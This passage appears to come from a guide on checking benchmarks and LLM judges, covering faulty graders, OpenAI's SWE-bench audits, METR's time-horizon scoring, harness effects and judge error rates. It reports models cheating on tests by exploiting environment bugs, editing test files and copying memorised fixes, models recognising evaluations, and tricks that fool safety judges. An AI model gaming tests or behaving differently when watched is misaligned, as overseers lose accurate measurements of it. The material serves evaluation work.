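Known-good submissions catch the opposite fault, where correct work fails. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, sets a "feasibility floor", which requires a known-correct solution and the program that checks it to run reliably within the benchmark's limits on time, memory and other resources. One successful run isn't enough, because if a correct solution runs out of memory one time in twenty, a perfect system will have a failure rate of 5%, twice the support assistant's launch limit.

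Changing the environment can also make a sound task impossible. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under restrictive security policies, replays each task's reference solution under the strictest policy before interpreting any agent's result. If that solution no longer passes, the evaluators try to write one that complies. Some tasks have no compliant solution because the policy forbids an action that the task requires, so evaluators can't learn anything about an agent from its failure on them.

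### One coding task, five submissions

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from bugs that volunteers have already fixed in open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. Hidden unit tests then grade its change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

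One task concerns a function in the mathematics library SymPy that finds the values of x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The bug report gives one example, with a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. An evaluator could check the grader for this task with five submissions:

| Submission | Correct verdict | What the opposite verdict would reveal |
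|---|---|---|
| The old code, unchanged | Fail | The tests don't detect the bug |
| The project's own fix | Pass | The environment or the tests are broken |
| A patch that adds 0 to every answer | Fail | The tests look for 0 without checking that it is a solution |
| A patch that handles only the example in the report | Fail | The tests cover a single case |
| A correct fix written from the report alone | Pass | The tests require something the report leaves out |

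OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models often correctly fix the bug described in one task but still fail its tests. The project's developers had fixed three bugs in one change, and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. SWE-bench selects its tests by running them on the unchanged code and on the project's own fix, but this problem shows up only when the tests are run on an independent fix.

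The project's own fix could not have exposed this problem, because the developers wrote the tests to go with it. A reference solution that passes shows only that the grader accepts one correct answer. To find out whether it accepts others, someone who has read only the description has to write another solution. The same check would catch the problem in a task from the code-checking tool Pylint, where the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention that name, so a working solution that uses a different one fails with an import error.

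### Planting faults in the grader

The two bad patches in the table test the grader. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, also tests the checks themselves by planting faults in a working grader and counting how many the checks catch. One faulty grader passes everything, another does not check the database, and another rejects a correct answer because of a harmless difference in spelling. Chen built 21 faulty versions for each of three test environments, 63 in total. Of these, 57 demonstrably behaved differently from the correct grader, and the checks caught 54 of these 57.

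All three misses were the same fault, one in each environment. The faulty grader suppressed its own error messages, so the check for badly handled errors found none to examine and recorded "not applicable". Evaluators who run such checks should ask for a reason whenever a check records "not applicable". Chen wrote both the faults and the checks, so the result of 54 out of 57 doesn't show what share of unknown faults the checks would find.

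The method did uncover a real fault in Chen's own set-up for τ-bench. The benchmark's grader resets the database and carries out the reference solution to work out what the database should look like at the end of a task, and it doesn't then restore the state the agent left. This does no harm in the benchmark's own software, which never uses the database again. But Chen's software graded each conversation a second time after it had ended, so the second grading compared the reference solution's result with itself.

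Chen replayed the recorded actions of all 4,320 conversations against a clean database. The corrected failure rate was 34.5%, up from 5.7%. Before the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest success rate at 98.0%, though its lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was too small to be meaningful. Afterward it was nearly nine points behind Qwen3.7-Plus, a gap that chance doesn't easily explain. A single run of a do-nothing agent would have exposed the error, because the old grading gave a pass on the database check to an agent that made no changes and said goodbye.

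### Faults in published benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned their experience with such faults into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One part covers task validity, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Another covers outcome validity, meaning that the grader's verdict matches whether the agent succeeded. The rest concerns reporting. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten. They then ran experiments to see how much the faults changed scores. These are some of the results, including one from CVE-Bench, a security benchmark they revised separately:

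| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance coding) | Agents can alter the test files | An agent can score 100% with no task solved | Confirm that agents cannot write to the tests |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the input values but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high | Submit code that works for only one shape |
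| CVE-Bench (attacks on web software) | Grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5% too high | Submit the command in a form that never runs |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (using a browser) | Live websites have changed since the makers wrote the grader | 28 points too low for one agent | Rerun known-good solutions regularly |

The last column is an inference from how each fault works. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken, although the same tasks may have worked when the benchmark came out. A team therefore has to repeat its checks whenever something outside its control can change. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that a fixed rule trivially agrees with itself, so rerunning the grader on the same output can't replace these checks.

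Newer benchmarks have begun to report whether they meet the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through the checklist's three parts and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. This disclosure is useful, but it is a self-assessment, and a ticked item doesn't show how large the remaining errors are.

### Reading passes as well as failures

Controls can only find faults that somebody thought to test for, so evaluators also need to read what the system did in a sample of real runs. They tend to read the failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 runs that graders had scored as failures, drawn from five benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that this can reveal runs wrongly scored as failures but not runs wrongly scored as passes. Rechecking an answer key only where a model lost marks creates the same bias.

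Suppose a grader fails 100 of 1,000 coding submissions. Reviewers read all 100 and find that 20 of them work, which leaves 80 failures. They then read a random 100 of the 900 passes and find three that don't work. That suggests about 27 wrong passes and a total of 107 failures, more than the grader reported. The estimate is rough (the 95% interval is about 6 to 77 wrong passes), but without it the reviewers would have reported 80 failures and been confident that the grader's count was too high, when it was probably too low.

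An analysis by Yu and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, without correctly repairing the code.

### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified came from a label audit. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, covering 138 of the 500, chosen because its model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

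OpenAI judged that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for extra features, as in the SymPy task. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI examined only problems that a strong model struggled with and left the benchmark's other 362 unexamined, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The roughly 82 problems it found faulty are 16% of the full 500.

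The best published score at the time was 80.9%, or about 95 failures. As with GSM8K, the 82 faulty problems can't simply be subtracted from the failures, because models pass some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it used the project's release notes to supply a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't ask for. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes, evidently from training data, so the benchmark's results included undeserved passes as well as undeserved failures.

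OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

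The true share could be above that range, because nobody examined the other 445 tasks in the same depth and the filter may have missed faults in them. It could also be below the range, because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, with no ordinary ones mixed in, and "not broken" wasn't the most common verdict on any of them.

The engineers also found more tests that let incomplete work through than the agents did, naming this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, against the agents' 4.1%. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark and failed about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents and researcher judged broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers did. Weak tests could account for some of these passes and copying for others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing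 company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

OpenAI ran both audits, and its models compete on both benchmarks. A company whose models have stopped improving on a test benefits from showing that the test is at fault. But OpenAI had to disown one benchmark it had helped create and another it had recommended a few months earlier. It also published examples that anyone can check against the original code, so the individual faults are better established than the percentages, which depend on how strictly reviewers define "broken".

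### How the scoring rule changes the result

Even with sound tests, evaluators must decide how to treat a system that gets the right result by breaking the rules. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, faced this decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert, and reports a model's "time horizon", the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. On some tasks it exploited bugs in the environment to get information about the hidden tests.

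| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure counts cheating as failure, which is appropriate if the model is required to solve the task within the rules. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating runs isn't neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

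The usual rule also depends on catching the cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, which several reviewers then check. Any cheating this process misses still counts as success. An evaluator could measure this error by adding known examples of cheating to the runs and counting how many the process flags.

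The statistical model that turns passes and failures into a time horizon can introduce errors too. METR assumes that, for a task that takes a person time t,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted this curve. The old method penalized large values of β, which made the curves too shallow and stretched the estimates for the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

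When METR's analyst replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, so the fitted curve has to slope gently, and a gentler curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. An estimate that goes down when performance goes up is a good sign that the formula doesn't fit, and anyone with the data can run this kind of check.

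The task lengths are also uncertain. When METR (2026) released the current version of its test suite in January, it had timed people completing only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other lengths were estimates. The March analysis found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. It suggested that correcting for this noise might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, with a plausible range from no change to 60%. The Decoder notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

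### The software around the model

The program that passes a model its instructions, runs its actions and manages its memory is often called a harness. It can matter more than the model's own settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. Its scores reflect how efficiently a model plays compared with people, so 60% doesn't mean that it solved 60% of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses:

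| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for the model. The model did better on the Adapter with no extra reasoning than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

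OpenAI had argued in July that this kind of setting was lowering its models' scores. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. The model scored 38.3% with its reasoning retained and old messages condensed. OpenAI gains from a set-up that raises its scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of the later model show a large effect in the same direction.

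ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Adapter to see what a model can do with the memory features it was built to use. It is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

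The support assistant's launch rule concerns one service, so the company should test the assistant with the memory, tools and time limits that customers will get. If the company has to change the harness, it can run the same systems on the same tasks in both versions, as METR did when it replaced its testing software. Two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old software. The company can also check its set-up by reproducing a published result. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center reproduced OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4 before testing other models on the benchmark. A match shows that two set-ups agree, but both may use the same faulty tests.

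### When the system recognizes the test

A language model's behavior can depend on whether the conversation looks like a test, because everything in the conversation is part of its input. Suppose the support assistant fails in 4% of conversations that look real but only 1% of those that look like tests, and 60% of the company's test conversations look like tests. The measured failure rate will be 2.2% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4%), so the assistant meets the 2.5% limit and launches, but it fails in 4% of real conversations. Testing can also overstate the failure rate, for instance if a model that recognizes a coding test tries to game the grader instead of doing the task.

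Some current models reason about being tested. While solving a SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." METR observed what it calls substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. These observations show that models sometimes recognize tests, but not how often they do or how much it changes their results. Counting such remarks wouldn't give a reliable rate either, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

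Measuring how well the assistant recognizes tests requires real conversations for comparison. The company could show the assistant 200 test conversations and 200 from actual service, with customers' details removed, and ask which are tests. If it labels 150 of the test conversations (75%) and 60 of the real ones (30%) as tests, the gap of 45 percentage points is evidence that it can tell them apart. Without the real conversations, an assistant that called everything a test would seem to have perfect recognition. This experiment measures what the assistant can do when asked, and it may not use the same signs while helping a customer.

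To measure the effect on failures, the company has to change the signs of a test and keep the tasks the same. It might run 2,000 conversations with obviously invented customer names and account numbers, and 2,000 with realistic ones. If the failure rates are 1.5% and 3.0%, the difference is 1.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.4. That would be good evidence that the invented details make the assistant look better than it is. But if the rates are equal, the assistant may have recognized both sets as tests from something else, such as customers who never make a typing mistake.

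Realism checks have the same limitation. Typically, people or another model try to sort test conversations from real ones. If they succeed, the company can use their reasons to decide what to fix. If they do no better than chance, the company knows only that these judges couldn't find a difference, and the assistant may notice details that they missed. Realistic conversations may also be unrepresentative. For example, every test customer could be believable even though the test leaves out angry customers.

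After a limited launch, the most direct check is to have experts label a random sample of real conversations and compare the failure rate with the test's for the same kinds of request. A gap could come from the model recognizing the test or from remaining differences between real and simulated customers, and the comparison alone can't separate these causes. METR relied partly on such evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company and shared incidents with METR. METR warns that if a future model shows much less bad behavior, it may have learned to avoid detection, and that evaluators can't rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests. They would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

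## Measuring a judge's error rates

Once a sound test environment has produced transcripts worth judging, the company uses the calibration set to measure how often the judge gets them wrong. The error rates are easy to calculate, and most of the possible mistakes come earlier, when the company chooses and labels the conversations.

### Building the calibration set

The company first has to freeze the judge: the exact model version, the prompt, the rubric, the settings and the code that turns the model's reply into a verdict. *LLJ Cards* (2026) offers guiding questions for documenting a judge. A change to any part of the judge can change its error rates, and Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that providers sometimes update hosted models silently. Rerunning a small set of labeled conversations every week would catch large changes. Before moving to a newer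 model, the company can run both versions on the same items, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) did with four releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

The conversations should come from the same source as the ones the judge will grade, because a judge's errors depend on the content being graded. A random sample would be ideal, but it would contain too few failures. If the assistant's true failure rate is about 1.2%, as the observation equation suggested, 500 random conversations would include about six failures. A judge that caught five of the six would have an estimated sensitivity of 83%, with a 95% interval of 44% to 97%. Experts would have to label around 16,000 random conversations to find 200 failures.

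The usual solution is to oversample likely failures and record each conversation's chance of selection. For example, the company could pick 200 of the 400 conversations that the judge flagged and 300 of the 9,600 that it accepted. Say the experts find 52 failures in the first group and one in the second. In the sample, the judge caught 52 of 53 failures (98%) and wrongly flagged 148 of 447 acceptable conversations (33%). Both percentages are far off for the full batch, because each flagged conversation in the sample represents two in the batch and each accepted one represents 32. With those weights, the sensitivity is 104 out of 136 (76%) and the false-alarm rate is 296 out of 9,864 (3.0%).

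The 76% estimate would have been 62% if the experts had found two missed failures in the second group instead of one. The company can get a steadier estimate by also oversampling conversations with signs of trouble that don't come from the judge, such as a customer writing again the next day. If the failures that the judge misses are concentrated in those conversations, the sample will contain more of them, each with a smaller weight. Inventing failures, for instance by editing a wrong refund into a good transcript, takes less work, but the judge may catch invented failures more often than real ones.

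In the running example, assume that the 200 failures are a fair sample of the assistant's failures and the 300 acceptable conversations are a fair sample of the rest. The company can then estimate the judge's error rates from plain counts. The 40% share of failures in the set doesn't affect these estimates, because the company calculates each error rate within one group.

As in a label audit, the experts should work blind, here without seeing the judge's verdicts. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of vague questions about images, had four people rate how appropriate the judge's scores were and reports a correlation of 0.82. This is evidence that people found the scores reasonable once they had seen them, but weaker evidence that they would have given the same scores themselves.

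Experts also need to apply the company's definition of a failure, which may differ from the question in the judge's prompt. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count the falsehoods asserted by AI agents working together. The judge looked for any statement incompatible with the facts, so it penalized agents for reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error when scored in the same way, so a better model would not have helped. The error was also correlated with the condition the study was comparing, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise. Experts who answered the judge's question would have agreed with the judge and missed the problem.

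Finally, the company should set aside some labeled conversations before anyone starts improving the prompt. If ten prompts each have a true sensitivity of 85% and err independently, the best of them will score about 90% by luck when all ten are tested on the same 100 failures. In practice their errors will overlap and the overestimate will be smaller, but only conversations that were not used to choose the prompt can give an unbiased figure.

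### The two-by-two table

These are the results for the support assistant's judge:

| | Experts say failure | Experts say acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 170 | 9 |
| Judge accepts | 30 | 291 |
| Total | 200 | 300 |

The measures follow from the columns:

| Measure | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 170 / 200 | 0.85 | 0.79 to 0.89 |
| False-alarm rate | 9 / 300 | 0.03 | 0.016 to 0.056 |
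| Youden's J | 0.85 − 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.76 to 0.87 |

(The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the textbook formula for rates close to 0 or 1. The one for J combines the other two.)

The false-alarm rate has the narrowest interval of the three, but its uncertainty causes the most trouble. In a batch of 10,000 conversations that are nearly all acceptable, a rate of 1.6% produces about 160 false alarms and a rate of 5.6% produces about 550. The difference of about 390 is larger than the 250 failures that the launch rule would allow.

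The judge may also handle some kinds of conversation badly, which a single table won't show. Suppose 40 of the 200 failures are billing disputes, and the judge catches 26 of those (65%) and 144 of the other 160 (90%). The total is still 170, but the judge's sensitivity will fall below 85% in any month when billing disputes make up more than a fifth of the failures. With only 40 cases, the interval for the 65% runs from 50% to 78%, so the company should sample more of any category it is worried about. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, had three people label 200 responses for each of five ways of phrasing a request. The judges agreed least with the human consensus on covert requests, where the humans also agreed least with one another.

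The table needs an extra row if the judge sometimes gives no usable verdict. In *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 returned a valid judgment on 99.5% of the 21,600 responses, but Claude Opus 4.7 returned one on 95.5%. The 4.5% left without a valid judgment is larger than the support assistant's launch limit. If the company drops conversations that have no verdict, it assumes that they contain failures at the same rate as the rest. It could check this by having experts label some of them.

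### A perfect record

A judge that makes no mistakes on its calibration set still has an uncertain error rate, as Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) note in *MemoReason*. They used a judge to decide whether a model's answer meant the same as the reference answer, and it agreed with a human annotator on all 200 randomly chosen examples. A judge that is right with probability p gets 200 out of 200 with probability p²⁰⁰. This falls to 2.5% when p is 0.982, so the lower bound of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy is 98.2%.

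They use 98.2% as the lower bound for both the judge's accuracy on matching answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. But the 200 examples include both kinds, so each rate is estimated from fewer than 200. If 150 were matches and 50 were not, the lower bounds would be 97.6% for matches and 92.9% for wrong answers. The judge could then be accepting up to 7% of wrong answers, even though it made no errors on the 200 examples.

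The same calculation applies to false alarms. If the support assistant's judge had flagged none of the 300 acceptable conversations, its false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 1.2%, about half the launch limit.

### When high agreement means little

Researchers often summarize a judge by its raw agreement with the reference labels. The support assistant's judge agrees with the experts on 461 of the 500 calibration conversations, or 92.2%. In the full batch, where about 1.2% of conversations are failures, the same error rates give 96.9% agreement. A program that accepted every conversation without reading it would have higher agreement, at 98.8%. The same is true whenever fewer than about 3.4% of conversations are failures.

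The program's kappa is 0, but kappa also varies with the failure rate, as it does for human raters. The judge's kappa is 0.83 on the calibration set and 0.39 on the full batch, while its Youden's J is 0.82 on both. A reader who has the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and the counts behind them can work out agreement or kappa for any failure rate, but can't work out the sensitivity and false-alarm rate from agreement or kappa.

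In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback. Human experts had already labeled GPT-4's feedback for an earlier benchmark, and labeling the feedback from five more models took about 200 hours. Across these six models, about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid because it gave wrong advice or referred to code that didn't exist. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. (The paper treats "valid" as the positive verdict, so its "true negative rate" is sensitivity here.) A judge with exactly those two rates would have a raw agreement of about 91% but a J of only 0.21. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the team's own summary,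 describes such a judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything".

The choice of judge could change the measured failure rate tenfold. For feedback written by one model, Qwen Coder Plus, the judges' estimates of the invalid share ranged from 2.4% to 24.8%, while the experts found 7.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge. Because so little of the feedback was invalid, most of its rejections would have been false alarms.

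Jain and colleagues tested one task, with judges from 2025 or earlier. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that newer judges also tended to be lenient when assessing whether medical answers expressed enough uncertainty when important facts were missing. On 50 items, GPT-5.5 was more lenient than the human reference on 16 and stricter on one. The counts were 16 and three for Claude Opus, 12 and three for Gemini, and 10 and four for Grok. A judge that is too lenient on this task makes a system look safer than it is. However, 50 items is a small sample, and the paper emphasizes the comparison with the stricter clinician, next to whom most raters would look lenient.

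Taking a vote doesn't help much when the judges are lenient in the same way. A majority vote of the 14 judges in the Singapore study caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A rule that rejected any feedback at least four judges had rejected caught 30.9%, but it also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. In the medical study, a majority vote that counted ties as acceptable was no closer to the clinicians' judgments.

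### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

If a judge's error rates depend on the material it judges, a good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Norman and colleagues tested this with 21 judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They used MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons between two answers, with human preferences), JudgeBench (350 items with objectively correct labels) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer).

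The judges' rankings changed considerably between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its table of ranks shows 15.) Gemini 3.1 Pro was first or second on all three benchmarks. Some of the movement means little, because the judges' kappas range only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, so a tiny difference on MT-Bench can move a judge several places. A judge's MT-Bench rank is almost no help in predicting how well it recognizes wrong answers.

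On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute these gaps to chance agreement, and they warn that an advertised "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Their warning about raw agreement is right, but chance can't explain the whole gap on MT-Bench. The benchmark has three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie), and they put chance agreement at about one third, which would turn 85% into a kappa of 0.78. Much of the gap probably comes from how the judges handle ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie and kappa apparently includes them.

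Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum protocol for validating a judge before deployment: report kappa, swap the order of the answers, repeat the runs, use at least two contrasting benchmarks, and check any very stable judge for position bias. This is a good way to shortlist judges. But it doesn't include labeling any of the outputs the judge will grade, so it can't supply the error rates the support assistant's company needs.

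### Position, length and self-preference

A judge has a bias when a feature irrelevant to quality changes its verdict. Evaluators isolate the bias by changing only that feature and checking whether the verdict changes.

Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular place, such as the first of two. Evaluators test for it by showing the judge each pair in both orders. A judge that picks the first answer should pick the same text when it appears second. The test matters even for a judge with a perfect score. If the better answer always comes first, as it does under one standard way of loading RewardBench, a judge that always picks the first answer gets a perfect score.

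Norman and colleagues report two measures. The net bias is how far the share of wins for the first position departs from one half, so 0 means no overall preference. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes the verdict. These are the figures for five of the judges, with a measure of how well each agreed with itself when repeated:

| Judge | Agreement with itself (MT-Bench) | Net position bias (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) |
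|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most self-consistent judge in the study and also the most biased by position. A judge with a fixed preference for one position repeats its mistakes, so consistent verdicts are not evidence of accuracy. MiniMax M2.7 had a net position bias close to zero, but swapping the order of the answers changed nearly one in five of its verdicts. These changes went in both directions and cancelled out, so an evaluator who reported only the net bias would miss them. Some of the changes probably reflect ordinary variation between runs.

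*CARE* (2026) cites earlier work that found judges reversed up to 30% of their verdicts when evaluators swapped the order of the answers. The best current judges reverse far less often, though smaller and cheaper ones still do so more than a third of the time on hard items. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so the figures may differ for judges that reason at length. A team that has to compare pairs can present each pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

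Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict, and the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They suggest that the problem is much smaller than it was in 2023, but they limit the claim to one comparison prompt and one way of measuring length. A correlation across real answers is also a weak test, because longer answers may differ in quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) adds that features such as length and formatting can predict the preference labels too. If the human raters were swayed by length, a judge with the same bias would agree with them and look accurate.

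A controlled test avoids this. The company could take 200 conversations, add a polite but uninformative closing paragraph to the assistant's final message in each, and have the judge grade both versions. If 14 verdicts change and 12 of them go from failure to acceptable, padding probably improves the judge's verdicts, since chance would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 80. The same design works for testing formatting, an apology or a confident tone.

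Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs or those of related models. It is harder to isolate because a judge that gives its own family high marks may be right, so the evaluator needs failures confirmed by people. Suppose a judge flags 70 of 100 confirmed failures by a model from its own family and 85 of 100 by a model from another company. The 15-point difference (95% interval roughly 4 to 26) might mean only that the first model's failures are subtler, so the evaluator should run a judge from a third company on the same 200 failures. If that judge flags 84 of the first model's failures and 85 of the second's, self-preference becomes the likelier explanation.

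*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that this bias exists but gives no effect sizes. It also describes "preference leakage", which occurs when the judge is closely related to the model that produced another system's training data, and which gets worse as the models become more similar. In the medical study, leaving out judges from the tested model's own provider looked better than a majority vote, but the study presents this as a hypothesis to test on a larger sample. A company whose assistant and judge run on the same model has good reason to run the test itself, since none of these results shows how large its own judge's bias is.

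### Safety judges on unfamiliar outputs

Researchers who study attacks on language models use safety judges to decide whether a response is harmful. These judges often match human labels closely when their makers validate them, but attacks produce responses unlike those in the validation set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) identifies three changes that can affect a judge: the attack may distort the text, the model under attack may write in an unfamiliar style, and some subjects, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to judge than explicit violence. Using 6,642 human labels, it found that the accuracy of four specialized safety judges often fell to near chance under these changes.

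False alarms are especially damaging here because some attacks make many attempts. In a "best-of-N" attack, the attacker generates many responses and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 63% of the time. The attack then appears to have succeeded even though the model did nothing harmful. According to the paper, such errors account for part of the reported success of popular attacks.

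The human labels cover only responses that another automatic judge had flagged, because most attempts fail and labeling them all would have exhausted the budget. The study can therefore show that reported success rates are too high among flagged responses, but not how many harmful responses the first judge missed. The near-chance accuracy also applies only to this filtered, difficult set. The four judges are open models built as safety judges, so the result may not hold for a current general-purpose model in the same role.

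Style can also cause missed failures. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four open safety judges on outputs rewritten in different styles and on outputs altered to deceive them. It reported false alarms separately from harmful outputs judged safe. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which small modifications led a safety judge to classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites another experiment in which adding an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Both figures are worst cases. They suggest that some judges rely on the tone of a refusal, which normally accompanies a safe response but doesn't guarantee one.

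The support assistant's judge could have the same weakness, since a customer-service model apologizes often. If every acceptable conversation in the calibration set is polite and many of the failures are curt, the judge may score well by detecting rudeness. It would then miss a courteous message that gives out another customer's account details. The company can check for this by calculating sensitivity separately for polite failures.

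### Can a judge stand in for a human rater?

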